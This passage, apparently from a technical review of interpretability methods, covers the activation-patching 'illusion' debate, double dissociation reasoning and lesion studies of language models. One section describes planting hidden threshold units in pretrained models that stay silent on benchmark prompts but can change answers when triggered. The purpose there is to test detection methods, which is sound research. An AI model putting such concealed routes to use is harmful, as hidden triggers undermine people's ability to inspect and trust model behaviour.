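To find a real case, the researchers looked at the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It sits between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. The researchers made the swaps between prompts that differed only in the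 order of the two names. For comparison, they also searched the whole residual stream after layer 8.

| What they swapped at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
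| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while swapping the whole MLP slightly increased it. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its ignored part. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its ignored part, which is the part that the three name movers don't use when computing where to attend. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything written at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can send the same signal around the swap.

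### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but regard them as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that a direction the network uses may well include a part that later layers ignore, because natural activations need not vary only in ways that affect later layers. A test that removes the ignored part could therefore reject a direction the network uses.

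Wu and colleagues use the copying network as their example. The true direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which the output weights map to zero, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output. They calculate that swapping along the second part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, one fifth of the full effect, so the test would flag the true direction as an illusion.

This result depends on the vector's length. The part that affects the output is only about 0.45 long, and the code that Makelov and colleagues used rescales it to length 1. The swap then gives an output of 5, so rescaling removes the drop, whereas Wu and colleagues expected it to make the drop even larger. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the rescaled part is the same for both candidates. The copying network is therefore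 too simple to show whether the test can distinguish true directions from illusory ones.

They also criticise the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction switched the answer on only 4.2% of prompts. They had seen accuracies of around 85% in their own work on a larger model, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

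Makelov and colleagues had addressed some of these points in their original paper. They argued that because several heads carry the position signal, a single component that removes half of the logit difference has a large effect, and three such components would change the answer. They also considered the possibility that the MLP does carry the signal, in two directions whose effects cancel out. They thought this unlikely because they could find an equally effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They argued that such a direction should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate.

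They concede that the labels depend on what counts as a component. Rotating the axes of the copying network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the true one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the outputs of attention heads. They think this would describe the network less well, because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

No separate rejoinder followed, but the conference version was slightly more cautious. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined as a co-author. In this version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect is strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset, and they describe as informal their argument that the effect is common.

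The experiment with random weights is the strongest evidence in this exchange, because if the search succeeds equally well in an MLP that has learned nothing, its success can't show what the trained MLP does. But the criticism about accuracy is also sound, since a researcher who relied on accuracy would not have been misled by a direction that worked 4% of the time.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

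Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect in a second experiment. They used DAS to look for directions in an MLP of GPT-2 XL along which transplanting the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Transplanting along these directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and transplanting the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

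Wu and colleagues object that each fact direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. Such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, and many directions could do that. So neither experiment found an illusory direction that was both strong and general. The IOI direction's effect carried over to new names and sentences, but it rarely changed the answer. The fact directions did change the answer, but each was fitted to only one pair.

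The experiment on facts may still explain a puzzle about model editing. Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, also developed a way to change a fact by adding a simple correction to an MLP's output weights $W$:

$$W' = W + p\,q^{\top}.$$

On an activation $h$, this edit adds $(q \cdot h)\,p$ to the MLP's output. The vector $q$ picks out the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $p$ pushes the model towards the new answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layers to edit, because edits also worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

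Makelov and colleagues propose that these edits work like the illusory swap. Removing the activation's value along a direction $v$ changes the MLP's output by $-(v \cdot h)\,Wv$, which has the same form as the edit. To match the edit, $Wv$ must point along $p$. This constrains only the part of $v$ that affects $Wv$, so the rest can be chosen to pick out the subject. An MLP in a suitable position could therefore support an edit even if it doesn't store the fact.

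The researchers converted real edits into interventions of this kind. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edits and the interventions had very similar effects. After the researchers removed the ignored part, the interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. This supports their explanation, although they didn't test whether related facts changed correctly. An edit can still serve its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

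### Staying closer to natural activations

One response is to make interventions less unnatural. Grant and colleagues add a second goal to DAS, which normally cares only about the model's answer. For each swap, they average natural activations from prompts where the variables already have the values that the swap is meant to produce. If $\hat h$ is the altered activation and $\bar h$ is that average, they minimize

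$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - \bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, \bar h)\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how much closeness matters.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, applying only the closeness goal to the directions under study reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes of input not used in the search.

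This remedy reduces both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling the two apart, and they acknowledge that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

### Hidden routes planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason, so there is nothing to check a detection method against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden routes to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In total, their experiments cover 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

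Each configuration with planted routes had 24 added units of the form

$$\max(0,\; u\cdot z - b),$$

where $z$ is the input to a later MLP at the last token and $u$ is a direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any prompt in the benchmark. Each unit is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes $z$ past the threshold, the unit switches on and can change the answer.

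The planted routes came in four types:

- Silent routes use new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking routes drive one of the model's existing neurons.
- Distributed routes drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range routes drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural.

The models performed two tasks with planted routes, agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are") and gender ("The king from Paris said that" calls for "he"). The interventions included full transplants of the residual stream at one token, additions of the average difference between classes, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted routes. If a successful intervention no longer produced the donor's answer, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

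In Liu and Chen's tests, measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones was a poor way to detect these cases. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and types of route, and a second measure, based on the local shape of the natural region, scored in the same range. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

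Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can open a hidden route, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. If so, keeping altered activations close to natural ones would not rule out hidden routes.

### Testing the later layers

Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of activity in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. If $s$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $s_c$ is the value with this clamping, the test score is

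$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(s)\,(s - s_c)\big)}{\text{median of } |s| \text{ on natural prompts}} .$$

Suppose the model's typical margin is 4. The intervention produces a margin of 3 for the donor's answer, and clamping lowers it to −1. The score is this drop of 4 divided by the typical margin of 4, which is 1, so unusual activity contributed as much as a typical margin. A change that has no effect on later layers scores zero.

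This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model for silent, hijacking and distributed routes. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check because these routes push individual neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test detects. Clamping practically switches off the planted unit in a silent route.

Clamping was much less reliable on the in-range routes, which are a fairer test. Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each later layer's activity onto a local approximation of the natural region. This version can catch unusual combinations.

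| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural activations | Clamping | Clamping after moving onto the natural region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
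| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version helped in most cases, but nothing worked reliably for Qwen on the gender task. Liu and Chen regard in-range routes as an open problem.

### Searches find the hidden routes

The planted routes also allow a better test of the concern that Makelov and colleagues raised, because Liu and Chen evaluated the directions on prompts outside the training set. On the gender task, they ran DAS in models with silent, hijacking or distributed routes. The planted routes supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100% of the cases where DAS succeeded. In GPT-2, DAS succeeded on about 90% of prompts in these models. A direction can therefore be strong and general and still work for the wrong reason, at least when someone has planted a convenient route.

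On the agreement task, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. DAS seems to use a hidden route when it is easier to use than the natural mechanism.

Liu and Chen also ran a search that could not use the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. If the real signal lies in those excluded directions, any success must come from something other than that signal. On the gender task in GPT-2, this search still succeeded on 12 to 26% of prompts, and it always worked mainly through the planted routes.

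Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped the ordinary search. In GPT-2 on the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted routes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on those routes.

### How often this happens in unmodified models

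Planted routes can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the IOI task for all but the smaller Pythia. They counted the successful interventions that scored above 1, which means unusual activity supplied more than a typical margin. The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for full transplants, average-difference additions and ordinary DAS, and it was zero for full transplants alone.

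The restricted search gave different results in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the one DAS had found excluded, the search succeeded on 24 to 33% of prompts, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The natural signal probably extends beyond the few excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the same search's 154 successes on agreement (32%) scored above 1, as did 10 of its 71 on gender. All these cases came from the last token at layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone beyond their usual range.

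Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted route to switch off, they can't confirm that the model used an unnatural mechanism. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later layers compensate for it.

The test behind the low rates elsewhere can also miss wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted routes, the same cutoff caught 80 to 94% of those that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range routes. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention. The results are good evidence that ordinary transplants on these tasks rarely depend on pushing individual neurons out of range, but unnatural combinations of in-range activations could still be common.

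### From an unnatural route to a wrong conclusion

Whether the last step of the objection holds depends on the claim. An unnatural route is acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the model's answer, or if the goal of zero ablation is to see how the model would perform with a head deleted. But the objection counts against claims about how the model normally computes its answer, to the extent that the effect came through an unnatural route.

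Liu and Chen tested transplants and additions to the residual stream, but not zero or mean ablation, so their low rates don't show how often ablations mislead. Ablations may be more likely to mislead, since Li and Janson found that using a better constant than zero would usually have avoided most of the damage from zero ablation.

The clamping test can't simply fill this gap. In the made-up network with the threshold of 8, the last neuron's output is always between 3.8 and 4.2 on natural prompts, and zeroing the head reduces it to 0. Clamping the neuron to its natural range would raise its output back to 3.8 and remove almost all the damage, so the network's dependence on the head's constant output would look like an artifact of the ablation.

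## Double dissociation: what crossed results can prove

Ablation and transplantation can rank the same two components in opposite orders. In the IOI circuit, name mover 9.9 has a larger effect than induction head 5.5 under denoising but a smaller one under noising. Such a reversal can look like proof of two mechanisms. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over a similar inference from double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, while damage to B does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity, meaning that separate parts of a system perform separate functions.

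### Why one dissociation is not enough

Suppose that after a brain injury, a patient can still add single digits but can no longer do long division. The injury may have destroyed a brain region that only division needs, or both tasks may draw on one general ability, and division may need more of it. If division takes 8 units of that ability and addition takes 3, an injury that reduces it from 10 to 5 stops division and leaves addition intact.

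Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in a 1955 review, *Physiological Psychology*. If damage to the temporal lobe impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch, sight may be more vulnerable to that damage. Teuber asked for a second lesion, elsewhere in the brain, that impairs touch about as severely and spares sight.

A crossed pair seems to exclude the explanation by difficulty. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of general ability left after lesions A and B, and let the scores on the two tasks be increasing functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of that amount. Then

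$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A does more harm to task 1:}\quad & f_1(r_A) < f_1(r_B), \quad\text{so } r_A < r_B\\
\text{B does more harm to task 2:}\quad & f_2(r_B) < f_2(r_A), \quad\text{so } r_B < r_A .
\end{aligned}
$$

Both can't be true. In the arithmetic example, an injury that stops addition must leave fewer than 3 units, which also stops division.

Tim Shallice (1988), in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, pointed out that this argument needs comparisons between patients on the same task. Suppose patient A scores 80% on reading and 60% on naming, while patient B scores 30% and 40%. A does better on reading than on naming and B does the reverse, but A outscores B on both tasks, so the crossed pattern may arise just because B has less of one shared ability.

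### From crossed deficits to separate mechanisms

The algebra rules out a single ability whose loss lowers both scores. To conclude that the tasks have separate mechanisms, a researcher needs further premises:

1. The damage is local, so each lesion removes the part under study and nothing else.
2. The remainder is unchanged, so the undamaged parts work as they did before.
3. The measures are comparable, so a lower score on either task reflects a loss of the ability that the researcher wants to test.

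An ablation in a neural network can satisfy the first premise exactly, because the researcher chooses which activations to replace. The second premise is less certain, because later components may compensate for the ablation.

Martha Farah (1994) argued in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* that the locality assumption, the idea that damage has only local effects, often fails. In one of Farah's examples, some patients lose knowledge of living things but keep knowledge of objects, and others show the reverse. These deficits can arise without separate stores for the two categories, though separate stores are the obvious explanation. Farah and James McClelland had built a network that stored visual and functional features, with no division by category. Living things had an average of 16.1 visual features and 2.1 functional ones, while nonliving things had 9.4 and 6.7. Damage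 to the visual features mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional features mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things.

The visual damage also weakened the network's knowledge of what living things do, because the few functional features of living things relied on support from the visual ones. The crossed result was informative because the network contained two specialised parts, but they specialised in visual and functional features rather than in the categories that the tasks compared.

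In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut studied a network, developed earlier with Shallice, that reads words by way of their meaning. Concrete words had about four times as many semantic features as abstract ones. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more. Severe damage to a group of "clean-up" units, which turn a rough pattern into an exact meaning, impaired concrete words more, even though both parts of the network processed every word. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites the original work on this network as evidence that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

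Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size in the same place. Some damaged copies of the network read concrete words better and others read abstract words better. A researcher who picked the extreme copies, as studies of single patients may do, could find a double dissociation that reflected only chance differences between lesions.

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater (1995) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Connectionist Modelling*. They trained networks on items that follow a rule and on exceptions to it. Some small networks showed crossed deficits, because one unit could matter a great deal for a few items. In larger networks, where processing was spread across many units, damage impaired the exceptions first and the reverse pattern disappeared. The two studies are compatible, since Plaut's network had pathways with different functions and Bullinaria and Chater's larger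 networks did not. Together they suggest that a crossed result in a large system is evidence of some specialisation, though the specialised parts need not correspond to the tasks.

### One quantity behind a crossed result

The algebra assumed that both scores rise with the underlying ability. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner (1988) pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single quantity can produce a crossed result if one score rises with it and the other falls.

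One of Khemais's small networks either read a symbol plainly or decoded it, depending on which side of zero a single score fell. One ablation pushed the score far enough that the network treated nearly every prompt as coded, and a larger one pushed it to the other side of zero, so that the network treated nearly every prompt as plain. These results look like a double dissociation between plain reading and decoding, even though one score controlled both.

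Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. If two measures depend on one quantity, and each only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, the measures must always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association occurs when they move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Detecting one requires at least three conditions, so a standard double dissociation with two lesions is not enough.

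### Proof or best explanation

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone (2001) asked in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* whether a double dissociation can ever be evidence against modules. Their main example was reading, where some patients misread irregular words such as "yacht" but can pronounce invented words, and others show the reverse. Few patients have only the deficit of interest, so researchers look for "pure" cases, and their theory of the modules determines which cases count as pure. When a patient doesn't fit the theory, researchers can exclude the patient or add a module. Van Orden and colleagues argued that this leads to an ever longer list of exclusions and modules.

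Shallice pointed out in 1988 that the existence of double dissociations doesn't prove that modules exist, even though double dissociations are a good way to find modules if there are any. He described several other kinds of system that could produce them, including one in which functions occupy overlapping regions of a continuous space.

In *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003), Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied to Dunn and Kirsner that no data in any science logically guarantee a theory. They argued that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms when such mechanisms explain the results better than the available alternatives. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the conclusion depend on which alternatives a researcher has considered.

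Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation can go badly wrong if the right alternative explanation isn't considered. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran three video games, and removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. Removing some of these stopped only Donkey Kong and removing others stopped only Space Invaders, which is a perfect double dissociation. But the chip has no module for either game, because its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that different programs use in different ways.

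He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. An account of a system can describe what the system computes, which algorithm it uses, or which physical parts carry out the algorithm. For example, a cash register adds numbers, may do so by carrying digits from one column to the next, and may be built from gears or silicon. Jonas and Kording correctly identified parts that each game needed, but their lesions didn't reveal the algorithm.

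### Two designs that look alike

A comparison of ablation and transplantation differs from a standard double dissociation, although both produce a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Two components, two tasks | Two components, two interventions |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The intervention | The task |
| Crossed result | A matters more for task 1, B for task 2 | A has the larger effect under denoising, B under noising |
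| Explanation it rules out | Both tasks need one ability, and the lesions differ only in severity | Both interventions measure one kind of importance |

The argument for the second design has the same form as before. Suppose each component $c$ has a single importance $q(c)$, and the effects of denoising and noising are increasing functions of it, $f(q(c))$ and $g(q(c))$. If A has a larger effect than B under denoising, then $q(A) > q(B)$, so A must also have a larger effect under noising. Both interventions must therefore rank all components in the same order. A reliable reversal shows that at least one of them measures something other than $q$.

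A crossed result doesn't show that A and B belong to different mechanisms. Planks may rank differently by length than by weight, though every plank has both. Similarly, each component has an effect in a clean run and an effect in a corrupted run, and the two effects can rank components differently even if all the components belong to one circuit.

### The reversal in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, in units of logit difference. The table gives the averages for three heads over 1,000 prompt pairs, with 95% confidence intervals.

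| Head | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | 2.575 ± 0.073 | 1 | 0.294 ± 0.037 | 12 |
| 10.10, backup name mover | 0.481 ± 0.031 | 4 | 0.113 ± 0.019 | 20 |
| 5.5, induction | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 19 | 1.082 ± 0.034 | 2 |

Head 9.9 has a larger effect than head 5.5 under denoising, by 2.555, but a smaller effect under noising, by 0.788. Both differences are much larger than the margins of error, so the two effects can't both be increasing functions of a single importance. The effect sizes are better evidence than the ranks because most heads have denoising effects near zero, where small differences can produce large gaps in rank. Head 5.5 ranks 19th with an effect of 0.020, while duplicate-token head 3.0 ranks 63rd with 0.000. The conclusion is about effects averaged across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation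 of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

These heads also pass Dunn and Kirsner's stricter test. The denoising effect rises from head 5.5 to 10.10 to 9.9, while the noising effect falls from 1.082 to 0.113 and then rises to 0.294. No single quantity could produce this pattern if each effect only rose or only fell as that quantity increased.

Even so, one circuit can produce a complete reversal. Suppose component P detects which name occurs twice and sends this signal to two interchangeable name movers, N1 and N2. Each mover outputs 1 if it receives the signal and the prompt contains the right name, and 0 otherwise. The model's score is 1 if at least one mover outputs 1. The clean prompt has both the repeated name and the right name, and the corrupted prompt has neither.

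| Component | Score gained by denoising | Score lost by noising |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 |

Denoising N1 inserts the answer directly, but noising it does no damage because N2 still works. Noising P stops both movers. Denoising P restores the signal, but the movers still don't have the correct name to copy. P and N1 are consecutive steps of one procedure, yet P appears important only under noising and N1 only under denoising.

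The reversal disappears if the researcher uses a different corrupted prompt, even though the network is unchanged. If that prompt keeps the right name and lacks only the repetition, denoising P also restores the full score. P and N1 then have equal effects under denoising, and P has the larger effect under noising. The reversal is therefore poor evidence of two separate mechanisms in the network.

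### Circuits crossed with tasks

The standard design, with two components and two tasks, tests for separate mechanisms more directly. Li and Subramani extended it to six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each task, they defined the circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then zero-ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

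Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablated that task's circuit, minus the average drop when they ablated the other five circuits. They used two search methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Both estimate the effect of patching every part without running each patch separately. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

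| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit. A researcher who tested only one task would have found its circuit necessary and might have missed that most other tasks needed the same parts. In one Llama model, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole MLPs.

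An average gap isn't enough to establish a double dissociation, although the gaps for neurons look like a set of them. If the circuits differed only in how much general damage their removal caused, the average gap could still be positive if the most fragile task happened to have the most damaging circuit. But the task with the least damaging circuit would have a gap of zero or less, so positive gaps on every task would rule this explanation out. Most tasks did lose far more accuracy without their own neurons than without another task's, but ablating IOI's neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged.

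Addition illustrates Teuber's concern. Removing the heads and MLPs that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the parts exclusive to a task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The result for addition is therefore a single dissociation, and addition may just be easier to disrupt.

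The neuron circuits are also less complete. At the median, about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of the heads and MLPs under EAP-IG and 78% under RelP. The crossed results for neurons therefore concern a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

### Double dissociation between subspaces

If neurons take part in several tasks, the separate parts may be groups of directions rather than groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues looked for such groups in recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one input step to the next. They learned a linear map that splits the hidden state into a subspace for task 1, a subspace for task 2 and a remainder. To ablate a subspace, they set its coordinates to zero at every step and mapped the result back to the network's own coordinates.

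They summarise the results in a double-dissociation index,

$$\text{DDI} = \max(0,\; d - e),$$

where $d$ is the smaller of the two intended effects (each task's drop in accuracy after ablating its own subspace) and $e$ is the larger of the two side effects (each task's drop after ablating the other subspace). If the two intended drops are 60% and 50% and the two side effects are 20% and 10%, the index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

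A positive index satisfies Shallice's requirement, because each lesion then impairs its own task more than the other lesion does. But a crossed result can also have an index of zero. Suppose lesion A lowers performance on task 1 by 90% and on task 2 by 10%, while lesion B lowers performance on task 1 by 50% and on task 2 by 40%. Each lesion still impairs its own task more than the other lesion does, but the index is zero because lesion B's side effect on task 1 (50%) exceeds its intended effect on task 2 (40%).

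Saha and colleagues tested networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. In one pair of tasks, the first required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second required it to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Each network used either softplus, an activation function whose output is always positive, or tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

| Network | Groups of neurons | Subspaces found by rotation | Subspaces found by a general linear map |
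|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating groups of neurons gave no double dissociation by this measure, but ablating subspaces gave a clear one. A researcher who finds no crossed result among neurons or heads therefore has weak evidence against separate mechanisms, because they may have divided the network the wrong way.

A search produces the map, so Van Orden and colleagues' concern applies here too. A flexible enough search might find a dissociation anywhere. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space equally and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the networks with 11 tasks, the index never exceeded 0.052 for pairs of tasks that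 share a computation, even at the most favourable settings. The search therefore doesn't create dissociations where none exist.

The subspaces also had to be large enough. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the motion or the colour well from single directions, but ablating one of these directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Ablating a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy by about 39% on motion and by less than 4% on colour.

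The same paper reports that syntax and meaning dissociate in language models, and content and style in vision models. Saha and colleagues checked, for example, whether sentences with the same meaning lie close together in one subspace and sentences with the same structure lie close together in the other. They didn't measure what an ablation impairs in these models, so the results show that the two kinds of information are partly separable, but not that the model uses them independently.

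### Artificial aphasias

Aphasias, language disorders caused by brain damage, provided some of the earliest evidence of specialised brain areas. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting, ungrammatical fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damaging groups of neurons in a language model, or the specialised subnetworks that some models contain, can reproduce such disorders.

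Roll and colleagues tested this idea more strictly by scoring models and patients on the same list of symptoms. They set some or all of the weights in one matrix to zero in five models with about a billion parameters, and used another language model to score 112,426 responses. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to an MLP and in 56.8% after damage to attention. MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sound structure of words.

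This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. But the two symptom profiles were only 3.73 percentage points apart, or 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole matrix, so neither kind of damage clearly spares what the other impairs.

The damaged models also differed from patients in how symptoms combined. In a sample labelled by speech-language specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with 3 in the models' texts. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but they attribute the human syndromes to how the human brain is organised rather than to the structure of language.

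The premise that the measures are comparable is especially problematic here. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), researchers used the errors of impaired language models to predict where a stroke patient with the same errors would have brain damage. When errors of meaning dominated, the predictions pointed to the ventral stream, one of the brain's two main language pathways. The pattern was different when errors of sound dominated. But the researchers had trained the predictor on patients, whose errors already follow this division, and they acknowledge that the dissociation may come from the predictor rather than the language model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues more generally that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about human cognition that may not hold for a model.

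*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compared lesions with steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations. To find a lesion, the researchers zero-ablated attention heads until a classifier labeled the model's output Broca-like or Wernicke-like. The classifier was trained mainly on patients' speech, and the model's task was to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers found Broca-like lesions in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like lesions in 17.

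This was not a dissociation between two language functions. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had selected each lesion for its effect on a single answer, so the crossed labels on those answers came largely from that selection.

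The researchers steered each model with the difference between its average activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech. This produced a crossed result that held on new prompts. The table gives the number of answers, from seven models, that at least one of two experts assigned to each type.

| Direction added | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

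Steering may have carried over when the lesions didn't because it used more data. The steering directions came from dozens or hundreds of transcripts per group, while each lesion search used one answer from one model. The contrast therefore doesn't show that steering is the better method.

The crossed table doesn't show that the two types have separate representations either. The Broca and Wernicke directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 in every model and task, so they mostly pointed the same way. After the researchers removed the direction common to all aphasic speech, the remaining parts pointed away from each other. Adding the Wernicke remainder alone made the classifier label the answer Wernicke-like in all 22 combinations of model and task.

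## When a disagreement shows distinct mechanisms

A component may score high under transplantation and low under ablation, or the reverse. Concluding from this that there are two mechanisms, or that the component has two functions, is an inference to the best explanation. The scores alone establish neither, so the strength of the inference depends on which rival explanations the researcher has ruled out.

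The table lists the rivals in the order in which I would be worth checking them.

 

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or saturated measurement | The disagreement disappears with a correct hook or a more sensitive score | Confirm what each hook changes, use a graded score, and compare with random components |
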